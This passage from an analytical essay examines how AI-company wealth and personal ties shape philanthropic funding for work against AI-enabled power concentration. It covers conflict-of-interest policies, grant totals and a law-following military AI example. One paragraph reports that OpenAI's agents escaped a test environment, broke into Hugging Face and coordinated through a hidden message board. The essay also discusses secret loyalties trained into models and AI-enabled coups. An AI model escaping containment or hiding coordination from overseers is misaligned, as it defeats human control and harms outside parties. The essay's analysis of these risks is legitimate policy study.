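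Even a thousandth of Reich's low figure would match the only public grant round on power concentration known in 2025, which was worth $4 million. In a few years, a shortage of money may therefore matter less to the field than where the money comes from. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points to the problem that the budget for scrutinizing AI companies falls when AI shares do, even if the need for scrutiny doesn't. Donors can avoid this by selling their shares early and holding other assets, but most of Anthropic's staff can't yet.

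### What owning shares does to a grant decision

A shareholder can pay twice for a grant that leads to stricter limits on her company, once when she makes the grant and again when her shares fall. Suppose that a $1 million grant for work on takeovers from inside AI companies raises the chance of a strict new law by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the law would cut the company's value by 10 percent. The expected loss on shares worth $H$ is

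$$0.001 \times 0.10 \times H = 0.0001H.$$

| Holder | Value of the shares | Expected loss caused by the grant |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | $10 million | $1,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, as reported for 2025 | $500 million | $50,000 |
| One Anthropic founder, before giving anything away | $20 billion | $2 million |
| The OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | $13 million |

The probabilities are invented, but the differences between the rows don't depend on them. The employee's loss is small enough to ignore. The founder would lose twice the value of the grant, and if she keeps her pledge, charities would bear four-fifths of that loss. The OpenAI Foundation would lose thirteen times the value of the grant, so a director who cared only about the foundation's charitable work could vote against the grant in good conscience.

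Owning shares in an AI company can also give a funder a reason to support a campaign for a new law, because a law that hurt the company's rivals more than the company itself would raise the value of those shares. Shares also give a funder no obvious reason to avoid work on a president's misuse of AI, unless the company depends heavily on government contracts.

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that he promised to put any returns back into his philanthropy and said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to improve safety. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he transferred the stake, by then worth a reported $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance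 of a conflict. He would no longer profit personally, but the charity still had an interest in the share price. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so if the charity has kept the shares, they may now be worth $2 billion or more. On the table's assumptions, the grant would then cost the charity an expected $200,000. That might tip a close decision but wouldn't rule out a grant the charity valued highly.

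Jaan Tallinn's giving is the best evidence that shareholders will fund critics. He too invested early in Anthropic, yet the largest Freedom Track recommendation in his 2025 grant round was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups that Transformer expects to receive little from sales of Anthropic's stock. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, has paid for 30 projects that make content about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But these groups mostly warn that the whole industry could lose control of its systems, which is easier for an investor to fund than a study of how Anthropic's own leaders might seize power.

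### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has the strongest tie to an AI company of any funder, because most of its wealth is OpenAI stock and all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's board chair, presents the tie as an advantage because the foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds. That is true, but owning the stock also gives the foundation a reason not to fund anything that would hold the company back.

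California handled a similar problem differently in the 1990s. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies, the deals moved their charitable assets into separate institutions, such as the California Endowment, each with its own governance. Critics also compare OpenAI's arrangement with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a drug company but has a fully independent board and a long record of large, regular grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's structure in 2025 with conditions on oversight, but acknowledged concerns about its board's independence.

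Unlike any other funder, the foundation has formal authority over OpenAI, so its directors could in principle order the company to adopt safeguards against a takeover without making a grant. But nearly all of them also direct the company they would be restraining.

The OpenAI Foundation's early grants give a mixed picture. In 2025 it gave $450,000 in general support to PICO California, a network of faith and community groups. PICO belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition critical of the company's restructuring. Its director said that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. The grant is evidence that the foundation doesn't always punish critics, although PICO mainly wants it to give more money away. OpenAI's program for research on AI's harms was worth only $2 million. Some observers called it "grantwashing", arguing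 that such small grants could compromise researchers while leaving the largest risks unstudied.

### Spouses, friends and former colleagues

Holden Karnofsky co-founded and formerly ran Open Philanthropy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once roomed with her brother Dario, the chief executive. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the development of the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of Anthropic's four directors in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI and disease.

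Such links can matter even when a grantmaker isn't protecting anyone's money. If she has known a company's leaders for ten years and trusts them, she may sincerely think a takeover by them is too unlikely to be worth studying. She may be right, because she knows them better than an outsider does. But applicants who want to study that danger then have to persuade the people least inclined to believe in it, and those people can record their doubts as an ordinary judgement about the proposal's quality.

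The clearest record of money following personal links is a grant to OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then still a little-known nonprofit lab, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for safety work and that it received no equity. The timing doesn't prove that the investment caused the grant, and neither transaction shows that a critic of OpenAI lost funding.

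Ties to AI companies don't necessarily make funders oppose criticism of those companies. A year after Politico reported that Muehlhauser had a seat on Anthropic's board, he complained that grantees too rarely criticized AI companies.

### Gifts from employees

Thousands of employees making modest gifts could shape the field more than one founder does, if enough of them favor the same kind of group. Transformer predicts that they will favor nonprofits that test models, research alignment or design practical rules, because this work fits Anthropic's plans. It says PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, is unlikely to receive their money. It quotes a forum commenter who said donors in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

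The table of expected losses suggests that money isn't the main reason. Losing $1,000 in share value won't deter an employee from making a grant when she is giving away millions. Her beliefs matter more, because she chose to work at Anthropic, probably thinking it is safer for a careful company to be at the frontier, and a group that wants to stop the company is telling her that she made a mistake. She is also likely to hear about charities from colleagues who made the same choice.

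Nobody can yet measure the effect, because most of the stock is still locked up. The prospect of the money could affect grantees sooner. A group that hopes for gifts in 2027 might soften a report in 2026, which would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

Anthropic's safety policy may give some groups a reason to refuse money from the company's employees. The policy requires outside reviewers of the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in it. Karnofsky has pointed out that this is difficult because many employees belong socially to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. A group might therefore have to choose between accepting employees' money and doing the reviews.

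### Access to models

Evaluators can test a public chatbot by buying access to it. But to find out whether someone has trained a secret loyalty into a model, they may need its weights, its training records and conversations with the people who built it, which only the developer can provide. If they expect the developer to cut them off after a critical report, they may soften the report or choose a safer subject, and more money from a donor can't solve this problem.

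Access to AI companies can also make criticism possible. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI systems. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and published a joint investigation describing how the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. Redwood had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025.

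This shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure, but it is weaker evidence that a company would let them investigate a possible power grab. OpenAI had an interest in learning why its agents misbehaved, whereas an investigator who asked whether its executives could give a model secret instructions would be investigating possible wrongdoing by her hosts. The Next Web's account mentions no pressure on the investigators, but such an account wouldn't reveal self-censorship before a visit, and a refusal of access might never become public.

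Access to AI companies matters least for research that relies on public documents. A lawyer who studies government contracts or a historian of coups doesn't need a company's permission. A funder worried about relying on companies for access could support more of this research, but it wouldn't be a substitute for technical tests for secret loyalties in AI models.

### What the conflict-of-interest policies cover

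The published policies differ most in whose conflicts they address. The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's policy covers its staff's conflicts. Anyone who investigates grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with the work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides what each conflict requires, such as disclosure to the other people who approve the grant, an independent reviewer or recusal. The policies of Longview Philanthropy and the grantees focus more on where their own money comes from.

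| Organization | What its policy forbids | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy, 2025) | Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list or use inside information; some must step aside from grants | Says nothing about the shares of the donors who pay for the grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donations from AI companies at the frontier, their founders, their board members and foundations they control | Doesn't mention ordinary employees or outside investors |
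| METR | Money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions | Other employees, though METR says it is stricter in practice and has declined donations |
| Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | Accepts money from large AI companies | Corporate funding itself |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Corporate money from developers of the most advanced AI and, "currently", gifts from their employees | Funders who have owned shares in such companies |

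Longview's rule bars Anthropic's founders from giving any of their $112 billion through Longview. Coefficient's published policy has no such bar, and Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not". In the debate with Reich, Berger said he expected the donors of well under half of the new money to defer to existing organizations like his.

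Pooled funds may create a gap in the stricter policies. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund that then makes a grant to METR, METR receives money it might have refused if the employee had given it directly. The brief statements METR and Tarbell gave about their rules don't cover such gifts. An adviser could close the gap by telling each grantee what share of a fund comes from AI company employees.

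Strict rules can also make a group more dependent on its other donors. Tarbell refuses donations from employees of AI companies, so it relies more on its largest donor, Coefficient, whose main backer invested in Anthropic. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. Transformer has its own interest in the subject because, as it discloses in the article, Tarbell publishes it and Coefficient is its main funder.

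Recusal works best when only a few people have a conflict. If most of the grantmakers who understand AI have friends at the same company, a replacement reviewer may share the outlook of the person they replace. In October 2025 the adviser acknowledged a version of this problem when it asked for more funders who could correct its blind spots.

### Accusations from opposite directions

Critics of Coefficient agree that its grants benefit Anthropic but disagree about how. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of not funding her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She thinks Coefficient's grantmaking is too gentle on AI companies. Conservative critics think it funds alarm about AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, says Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI's harms. Super PACs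 supported by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump have argued that the safety movement promotes regulation that will favor Anthropic.

Elmore may be right, but a funder might also doubt that a public campaign for a pause would work, or fear for its reputation, which was the main reason discussed in the dispute about Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, gave a general reply in 2023, when he told Politico that it was misguided to think that "we, our funders, or our grantees are motivated by pecuniary interests". His reply addresses the charge of greed but not the possibility that grantmakers simply trust Anthropic too much.

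The conservative case has been strongest on licensing. In 2023 several experts funded by Open Philanthropy wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that only a few companies could comply and that licensing would entrench them. Levine answered that the rules would burden only the companies building the most dangerous models and would therefore help start-ups, though many experts disputed this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition is some evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees were not serving Anthropic when they supported licensing.

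Funding for journalism has caused a similar argument. Tarbell pays the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News, with money from Coefficient, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It didn't compare the fellows with other technology reporters, who may write about the same topics. Tarbell's director replied that neither the center nor its donors have any control over what fellows write. But Tarbell's stated mission includes holding AI companies to account, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, so donors can choose to fund it for its subject without influencing individual articles.

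Both sets of critics should expect groups funded by Coefficient to criticize AI companies in general but spare Anthropic. Some grantees do criticize the industry. The Argument, a magazine that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy, ran a piece headlined "We need to be able to sue AI companies". A Tarbell fellow at NBC reported on OpenAI's legal tactics against its critics, in a story that disclosed the Future of Life Institute's support for Tarbell. These examples don't settle the matter, since a funder close to Anthropic might welcome criticism of Anthropic's rival. Transformer's article on Anthropic's wealth is better evidence, because it describes the company's links to Transformer's own main funder and prints Elmore's accusation. But it is only one article, and a fair test would compare how often grantees criticize each company by name.

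### Reich's objection to private influence

Reich's objection would apply even if donors disclosed all their shareholdings. He describes big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He thinks citizens of a democracy should scrutinize this exercise of power, not just be grateful for it. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while on his treadmill and deciding to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich says he also has ideas about schools while exercising, but he can't act on them in the same way. The public would also help pay for Gates's pilot through the charitable tax deduction.

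Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations. He thinks they are well suited to long experiments that companies and elected politicians won't attempt, provided the foundations then ask the public or a legislature to adopt what works. He warned that the closer a philanthropist comes to changing public policy, the greater the danger that the philanthropist becomes a plutocratic force.

Berger sees a billionaire's gift as the same kind of act as a small one, because both donors are acting on their idea of a good world. He finds Reich's demand for public justification too strict for a free society. He also argues that philanthropy can help people whom elections ignore. Those who would benefit from a malaria vaccine, for example, mostly can't vote in the United States and have little money to attract drug companies. Reich accepts that giving expresses donors' values but asks why this should entitle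 them to tax subsidies and so little accountability.

Work on extreme power concentration is a hard case for Berger's side. If people who got rich from AI fund it, some of those who control the companies may also decide which ways of restraining the companies get studied. The malaria argument also only partly applies, because most of the people such work would protect from a takeover in the United States can vote in American elections. The better defense is that a government can't be expected to fund scrutiny of itself generously, so someone else has to fund it first.

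Much of the work passes Reich's test. For example, a foundation could pay for the design of a registry for model weights and leave Congress to decide whether to require it. Voluntary promises by AI companies fit the test less well because no legislature votes on them. Reich also prefers that money aimed at the state support core democratic values rather than partisan projects, so he would probably approve of many of these funders' caution about party politics.

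### Charity-paid fellows in Congress and agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in government and pays their salaries. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. By October 2023, fellows were working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main partners on AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. A federal law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, allows nonprofits to pay for such positions.

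Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He compared the fellowships to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a foundation that only looked independent.

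Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program doesn't pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on AI risk or direct them to particular offices. He and Levine pointed to older programs that do the same thing, such as TechCongress. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, while also promising ideological diversity. The senators' offices said members or senior staff made the decisions. Zwetsloot's best argument is that Congress lacks its own experts, and offices without them are easier for corporate lobbyists to sway.

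Conservatives later made a broader accusation. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in 2024 that large AI companies were shaping President Biden's policy "from the inside" through such appointments, and he named Moskovitz. In 2026 the Washington Examiner obtained documents about Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

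The documents are less damaging than Cruz's accusation suggests. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such support still gives rich donors more influence than other citizens, as Reich would say, but it doesn't mean they gave orders.

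### Work on misuse by the same governments

Most of this criticism concerns what AI companies gain from friends in government. But people who want to advise a government, work in it or receive its money have a reason not to study how it might abuse AI, and this may be the greater danger for work against authoritarianism.

Government funding probably does little to directly support work against AI-enabled authoritarianism. Britain launched a £15 million AI alignment project in August 2025, according to Transformer. Alignment research makes models do what their developers intend, which helps to prevent an AI from seizing power by itself. It offers much less protection against an official who gives a reliable model abusive orders, and could even make the model more useful to that official. One British project doesn't show whether officials rejected proposals on government misuse, and smaller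 programs may fund such work.

Policy institutes have more to lose because they can depend on government for both funding and access. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile article by a campaign group, says that RAND receives more than half of its funding from the federal government. Open Philanthropy has also given RAND large grants for work on AI, including $5.5 million in April 2023. That month a RAND researcher sent other policy groups a plan for AI licenses. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the groups to keep it off the internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final. The episode shows how much this work depends on private conversations with officials, who can stop replying to anyone they consider an enemy.

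RAND says its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its findings, and CSET says it chooses its own projects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank that has received grants from Open Philanthropy, takes no institutional positions. Its head, Richard Fontaine, sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives CNAS a link to an AI company as well as to officials. Such rules can stop a donor from changing a report, but they don't stop a researcher from deciding not to propose a study because it might hurt her chances of a job at the Pentagon.

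The same fellowship program may discourage criticism of the executive branch in one placement and make it possible in another. A fellow in the Defense Department could hardly investigate the department in public, though she might improve a contract or warn a superior. A fellow in a senator's office can help question the department, write a law that limits it or prepare a hearing. The program also needs offices of both parties to accept its fellows, which gives it a reason to avoid projects that sound like an attack on either party's president.

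There is very little evidence that any of this has happened. These accounts include no example of a fellow who dropped a subject, a think tank that shelved a study of domestic misuse, or a funder that refused to support one to protect its access. In 2023, critics of Open Philanthropy's network complained instead that its focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Longview's 2026 call openly invited work on oversight of government AI, which is evidence against this kind of avoidance. Interviews with former fellows would be a good way to look for self-censorship, since many have left government and can speak more freely.

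Berger gave another reason for spending less on American democracy when Smith told him that Silicon Valley donors weren't investing in the democracy that had made their fortunes possible. He said that Coefficient does spend on it, but doesn't spend more because it is "not as neglected" as problems elsewhere, where fewer civic groups are at work. That is a sensible reason to leave voting rights or court reform to older foundations, but it is much less convincing for AI-enabled power grabs, which very few people work on.

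## Which interventions get funded and which do not

Philanthropy pays for a fair amount of research and journalism about who controls AI, and for some lobbying on AI safety in general. Among the grants with a published amount, very little money goes to lawsuits. None of these grants is specifically for detecting secret loyalties or advising companies on their military models, and none pays for election work. Charity law explains the lack of funding for election work but not the other gaps.

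### Longview's call for proposals

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call on extreme power concentration is the fullest public account of what a funder wants in this field. Longview expected to start with grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, lasting 6 to 18 months, so the largest would total $3 million. It also offered about three months of career funding to people who wanted to move into the field, such as former military officers, former legislative staff and investigative journalists.

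Longview listed twelve priority areas, and four of them would produce knowledge or bring more people into the field. Foundational research includes models of how a takeover might happen. Situation monitoring would track, among other things, agreements between governments and AI developers that both sides want to keep secret. Political economy research would study what happens when a government lives on AI revenue and no longer needs its citizens' taxes, much as some oil states can ignore their people. Field-building covers training programs, conferences, books and podcasts.

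Three more areas concern AI models and their developers. Under AI integrity, Longview wanted ways to detect secret loyalties. Company policy includes "red lines" for what a developer will supply to governments and under what conditions. Law-following AI is the attempt to make models obey the law even when a user tells them not to, and it could include a channel for a government's AI system to report illegal requests.

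Three areas deal with the state. Oversight of government AI covers tools to help courts, legislatures and inspectors general keep up with agencies that use AI, as well as procurement rules. On autonomous weapons, Longview wanted chains of command that don't put a whole network of machines under one person, and was less interested in current disputes about humanitarian law. On surveillance, it wanted model statutes and rules that would make agencies disclose what they buy from data brokers. The last two areas would spread capabilities more widely. One is AI tools that give journalists and judges expert research help, and the other is research on building more computing power in democracies.

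Litigation was not one of Longview's twelve priority areas. Longview mentioned it only in the career track, which would support a legal scholar developing a theory for future lawsuits. Longview would consider proposals outside the priority areas but was less likely to fund them.

Longview excludes partisan and election-related proposals, which may go further than charity law requires, since a group can take one party's side all year without mentioning a candidate. For work on company policy and government AI, Longview offered to fund "educational communication with policymakers and the public". That covers explaining to senators how contract terms could restrain military AI, but Longview didn't say whether grantees could also ask them to vote for a bill. It invited advocacy for international agreements on autonomous weapons, so it can't have meant to rule out all advocacy. Still, a founder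 who wants to campaign for a law has to guess what Longview will accept, and it is safest to propose a study instead.

Longview asked applicants to identify their projects' main risks, including that others might politicize the work, though it didn't require projects to be free of risk. An applicant whose project criticized a sitting president therefore had to write down the best reason for rejecting it.

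By late November 2026, nearly five months after the deadline, Longview hadn't named any recipients on the call's website. It planned to evaluate proposals as they came in, and some of its donors give privately, so it may well have made grants already.

### What other funders mean by concentrated power

Several funders with grants related to this subject are more concerned about market power than about coups. In late 2024 the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund, chose eight teams from 201 applicants to study the market power of AI companies. Its *Announcing the Global AI & Market Power Fellows* reports that the teams received between $40,480 and $70,000 each, with support from the Open Society Foundations. According to the fund's *AI & Market Power*, the teams found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control the cloud computing that AI startups depend on. Only one team studied military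 AI, receiving $70,000 to examine how armed forces contract with the developers of general-purpose models.

The Ford Foundation approved $1,015,000 in November 2025 for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, mainly to study the harms of unaccountable, concentrated power in that industry. This research is relevant to authoritarianism because market power can turn into political power, but a study of cloud contracts, for example, would be much the same even if nobody feared a takeover of the state.

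Humanity AI, the coalition of older foundations, gave the largest of its first grants to public education. According to the Mellon Foundation's May 2026 list of awards, AI Civics received $3 million to bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities use AI, and nine organizations received $500,000 each. The grant that comes closest to restraining the state went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, to protect civil rights and liberties through advocacy and contact with regulators. Other recipients will help colleges use AI responsibly or work on art and collective memory.

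The Future of Life Institute chose a wider range of projects in its round of up to $4 million. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* says that the institute awarded 13 grants and describes nine of them, without giving amounts. Two are for journalism, including a database that will track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. Three are for technical work, such as safeguards that users can't easily strip out of an open model. Three are for research on authoritarian uses of AI, surveillance law and how a distribution of power could become permanent. The last is for advising federal agencies on when national security should affect antitrust decisions about AI companies. None of the nine funds a lawsuit or a campaign for a bill, although the institute had listed legal remedies among the topics it would consider.

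The institute also told applicants that it didn't want projects that only added effort to existing checks on power. Longview would accept them if the applicant explained how they would hold up under AI. A funder that wants something new for AI will tend to pass over the courts and press freedom groups that a would-be autocrat usually attacks first.

Coefficient Giving approaches the subject through its concern with catastrophes. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered six subjects, including law, company policy and technical governance. Power concentration wasn't among them, though an applicant could have proposed a study of takeovers as threat modeling. Coefficient, then still called Open Philanthropy, did recommend a grant close to Longview's area of law-following AI. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* records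 the grant of $2,725,000 for Noam Kolt's research group to work on AI governance and "legal alignment", roughly the study of how law can guide what AI systems do.

Smaller technical projects had another possible source of funding in 2026. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* offered grants of about $30,000 to $100,000. Its topics included ways to coordinate AI systems without giving all the power to one model, laboratory or government. The call closed on October 31, and the institute expected to take about three months to decide.

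### Adding up the published grants

The count below uses amounts from the funders' announcements. The dated announcements are from between late 2024 and May 2026. The count includes the relevant recommendations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made for Jaan Tallinn in 2025.

| Type of work | Total | Grants counted |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $4,822,000 | Hebrew University, $2,725,000; AI Now, $1,015,000 from Ford and $500,000 from Humanity AI; eight market power fellowships, $479,000; Forethought, $103,000 |
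| Monitoring and journalism | $1,905,000 | Tarbell Center, $783,000; Pulitzer Center, $500,000; AI Lab Watch, $371,000; OAISIS, which helps whistleblowers, $251,000 |
| Technical safeguards | None for this purpose | |
| Company policy | None for this purpose | |
| Litigation and legal advocacy | $251,000 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, $150,000; Legal Safety Lab, $101,000 |
| Agency rules | $500,000 | Center for Democracy and Technology |
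| Legislation | $3,306,000 | AI Policy Institute, $1,635,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $772,000; Encode, $516,000; Secure AI Project, $383,000 |
| Public education and campaigns | $3,000,000 | AI Civics |
| Elections | None | |

The total is $13.8 million, but the rows follow different standards, so the table overstates funding for every kind of work except research. The research row includes only grants that concern power over AI or legal limits on it. It leaves out general institutes such as RAND's technology and security center, which was recommended for $1.02 million. The other rows would be nearly empty under that standard, so they include groups that work on AI policy or safety in general. None of the four groups in the legislation row exists mainly to prevent power concentration.

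Even the research row includes little work on extreme power concentration as Longview defines it. The closest grant is one of the smallest, $103,000 to Forethought, a research nonprofit that popularized the idea of an AI-enabled coup.

The largest omission from this count is private gifts. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports plans to spend at least $4.1 million in 2026, about forty times what the group got from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The count also leaves out the Future of Life Institute's 13 grants, which would average about $308,000 if the institute spent the full $4 million. It excludes Longview's private funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, most of Coefficient's governance grants, and lawsuits that older civil liberties groups bring over government surveillance. Donors to these older groups may not think of the work as AI policy. Most recipients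 can spend their money on several kinds of work, so a grant in the legislation row may pay for some research.

All the money in the litigation and legislation rows came from Tallinn, a pattern that probably holds despite these omissions. If he changed his mind, or if his fortune shrank with the value of AI shares, the published funding for both would largely disappear.

### Where the constraints apply

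| Type of work | Charity law | Political risk | Funders' ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No limit | Low, unless it examines a sitting president | Matter if it examines a company's leaders |
| Monitoring and journalism | No limit | High if it follows federal agencies | Matter if it follows companies |
| Technical safeguards | No limit | Low | Strong, because developers control access to the models |
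| Company policy | No limit | Low | Strong, because donors may own shares in the company |
| Litigation | No limit | High if the government is the defendant | Depend on the defendant |
| Agency rules | No limit | Moderate | Advisers may fear losing access to officials |
| Legislation | Charities may lobby up to a limit; foundations may not earmark money for it | Moderate | Matter if the law would cost companies money |
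| Public campaigns | Tightest lobbying limit once they ask people to press legislators | High | Matter if the campaign attacks a company |
| Elections | Barred | Highest, since the public can see most donors' names | Companies and their staff are among the main donors |

The ratings for risk and ties are judgements based on how the constraints work, and no one has measured them. The ratings for charity law are more certain. The law doesn't restrict six of the nine kinds of work, including litigation, so it can't explain why litigation received about a twentieth as much as research.

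### One idea in six forms

Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters. Suppose a lawyer and an engineer want military AI systems to refuse such orders too. They can write a paper, help elect a candidate, or do something in between, but fewer funders will support their work as it moves from research toward electoral politics.

A paper is the easiest form of this work to fund. The Institute for Law & AI published an article introducing law-following AI in 2025 (LawAI, 2026), and Good Ventures, Longview and the European fellowships have all paid for or invited work of this general kind. The hardest question for a paper on law-following AI is whose reading of the law the model should follow. If the model defers to the government's lawyers, a president who controls them can have them declare any order lawful. If it predicts what a court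 would decide, whoever trains it to make that prediction gains influence over the army.

The next form is a technical test. The engineer writes several hundred realistic orders, military lawyers label each one as lawful or unlawful, and she measures how often a model refuses each kind. She has to count wrongful refusals carefully because nearly all real orders are lawful. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the model refuses 95 percent of unlawful orders and 1 percent of lawful ones. The share of its refusals that are correct is then

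$$\frac{0.95 \times 1}{0.95 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 999} \approx 0.087.$$

More than nine refusals in ten would block a lawful order, and no army would accept such a system. To do better, the researcher needs to test the model that the army will use. Longview would have considered paying for this, and Coefficient's call covered model evaluations. But a grant can't give her access to a military model. The developer would have to consent, and probably the Defense Department too.

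She might instead advise the developer on its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Forethought does this kind of work. Its *Donate* says the organisation advises staff at leading AI companies on some of the risks it has studied, and its plans for 2026 included how models should respond to people who seek power. Longview invited proposals for such specifications, including ones for military models. Ties to a company can help with this work, because a developer is more likely to listen to someone it knows, but they also make it harder for her to say publicly that the company ignored her.

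Forethought's funding shows that a project can pass an adviser's review and still not suit the adviser's main donor. Its leader wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that Coefficient was recommending the group to other donors but had confirmed that Forethought didn't fit Good Ventures' preferences at the time. He didn't know why. Power concentration could be the reason, but Forethought also studies the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and deals with AI systems, and any of these might be the reason instead.

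The fourth form is a comment on a procurement rule. The Pentagon proposes standard terms for buying AI, and the lawyer submits a clause requiring models to refuse plainly unlawful orders and record each refusal. Charity law doesn't treat this as lobbying, so even a private foundation could write the comment itself. Longview's government oversight area covers procurement research, and the Center for Democracy and Technology could use its Humanity AI grant to engage with regulators on such a rule. Political risk is more serious here because the lawyer is publicly telling a particular department that its own leaders might give it illegal orders.

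A later defense secretary could delete the clause, so the lawyer may want Congress to put it into law. Campaigning for a bill is lobbying. A public charity can lobby within the limits of the 501(h) scale, and a foundation can support that work with money it hasn't earmarked for the campaign. Longview's published wording covers teaching legislators about the idea, but doesn't clearly cover asking for their votes. Tallinn's grants to advocacy groups show that he will fund lobbying on AI, although none was for this purpose.

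If the bill stalls, the last option is to support a candidate who promises to pass it. No charity or foundation can pay for that. Tallinn, an Estonian, couldn't use his own money either unless he held a green card. An American donor can use money for which she has taken no tax deduction, even if her foundation has to stop at an earlier stage. Moskovitz has paid for national political work himself, while his foundation, Good Ventures, kept to charitable grants.

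| Kind of funder | Last form that its published grants or calls clearly reach | Why it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| Research fellowship, such as the European fund's | Paper | The program pays for investigations |
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient | Advice to a company or agency | A private foundation may not earmark money for lobbying; its own preferences may stop it sooner |
| Longview's public call | Comment on a procurement rule | It offers "educational communication" and is silent on lobbying for bills |
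| Humanity AI's pooled fund | Comment on a procurement rule | Its grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology names regulators, not a bill |
| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Campaign for a bill | Election law restricts foreign citizens, and charities may not do election work |
| American donor using taxed money | Candidate | Only limits on direct gifts to candidates |

Funders thus stop supporting the idea as it takes forms that are harder to reverse. A company can rewrite its specification in an afternoon, and a new defense secretary can change a contract clause within months, but a statute lasts until Congress repeals it. The paper was still worth funding, because nobody can draft a sensible bill until somebody has worked out how a model should handle an order that looks valid, and that question was still open in 2026.

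### Are there too few strong proposals?

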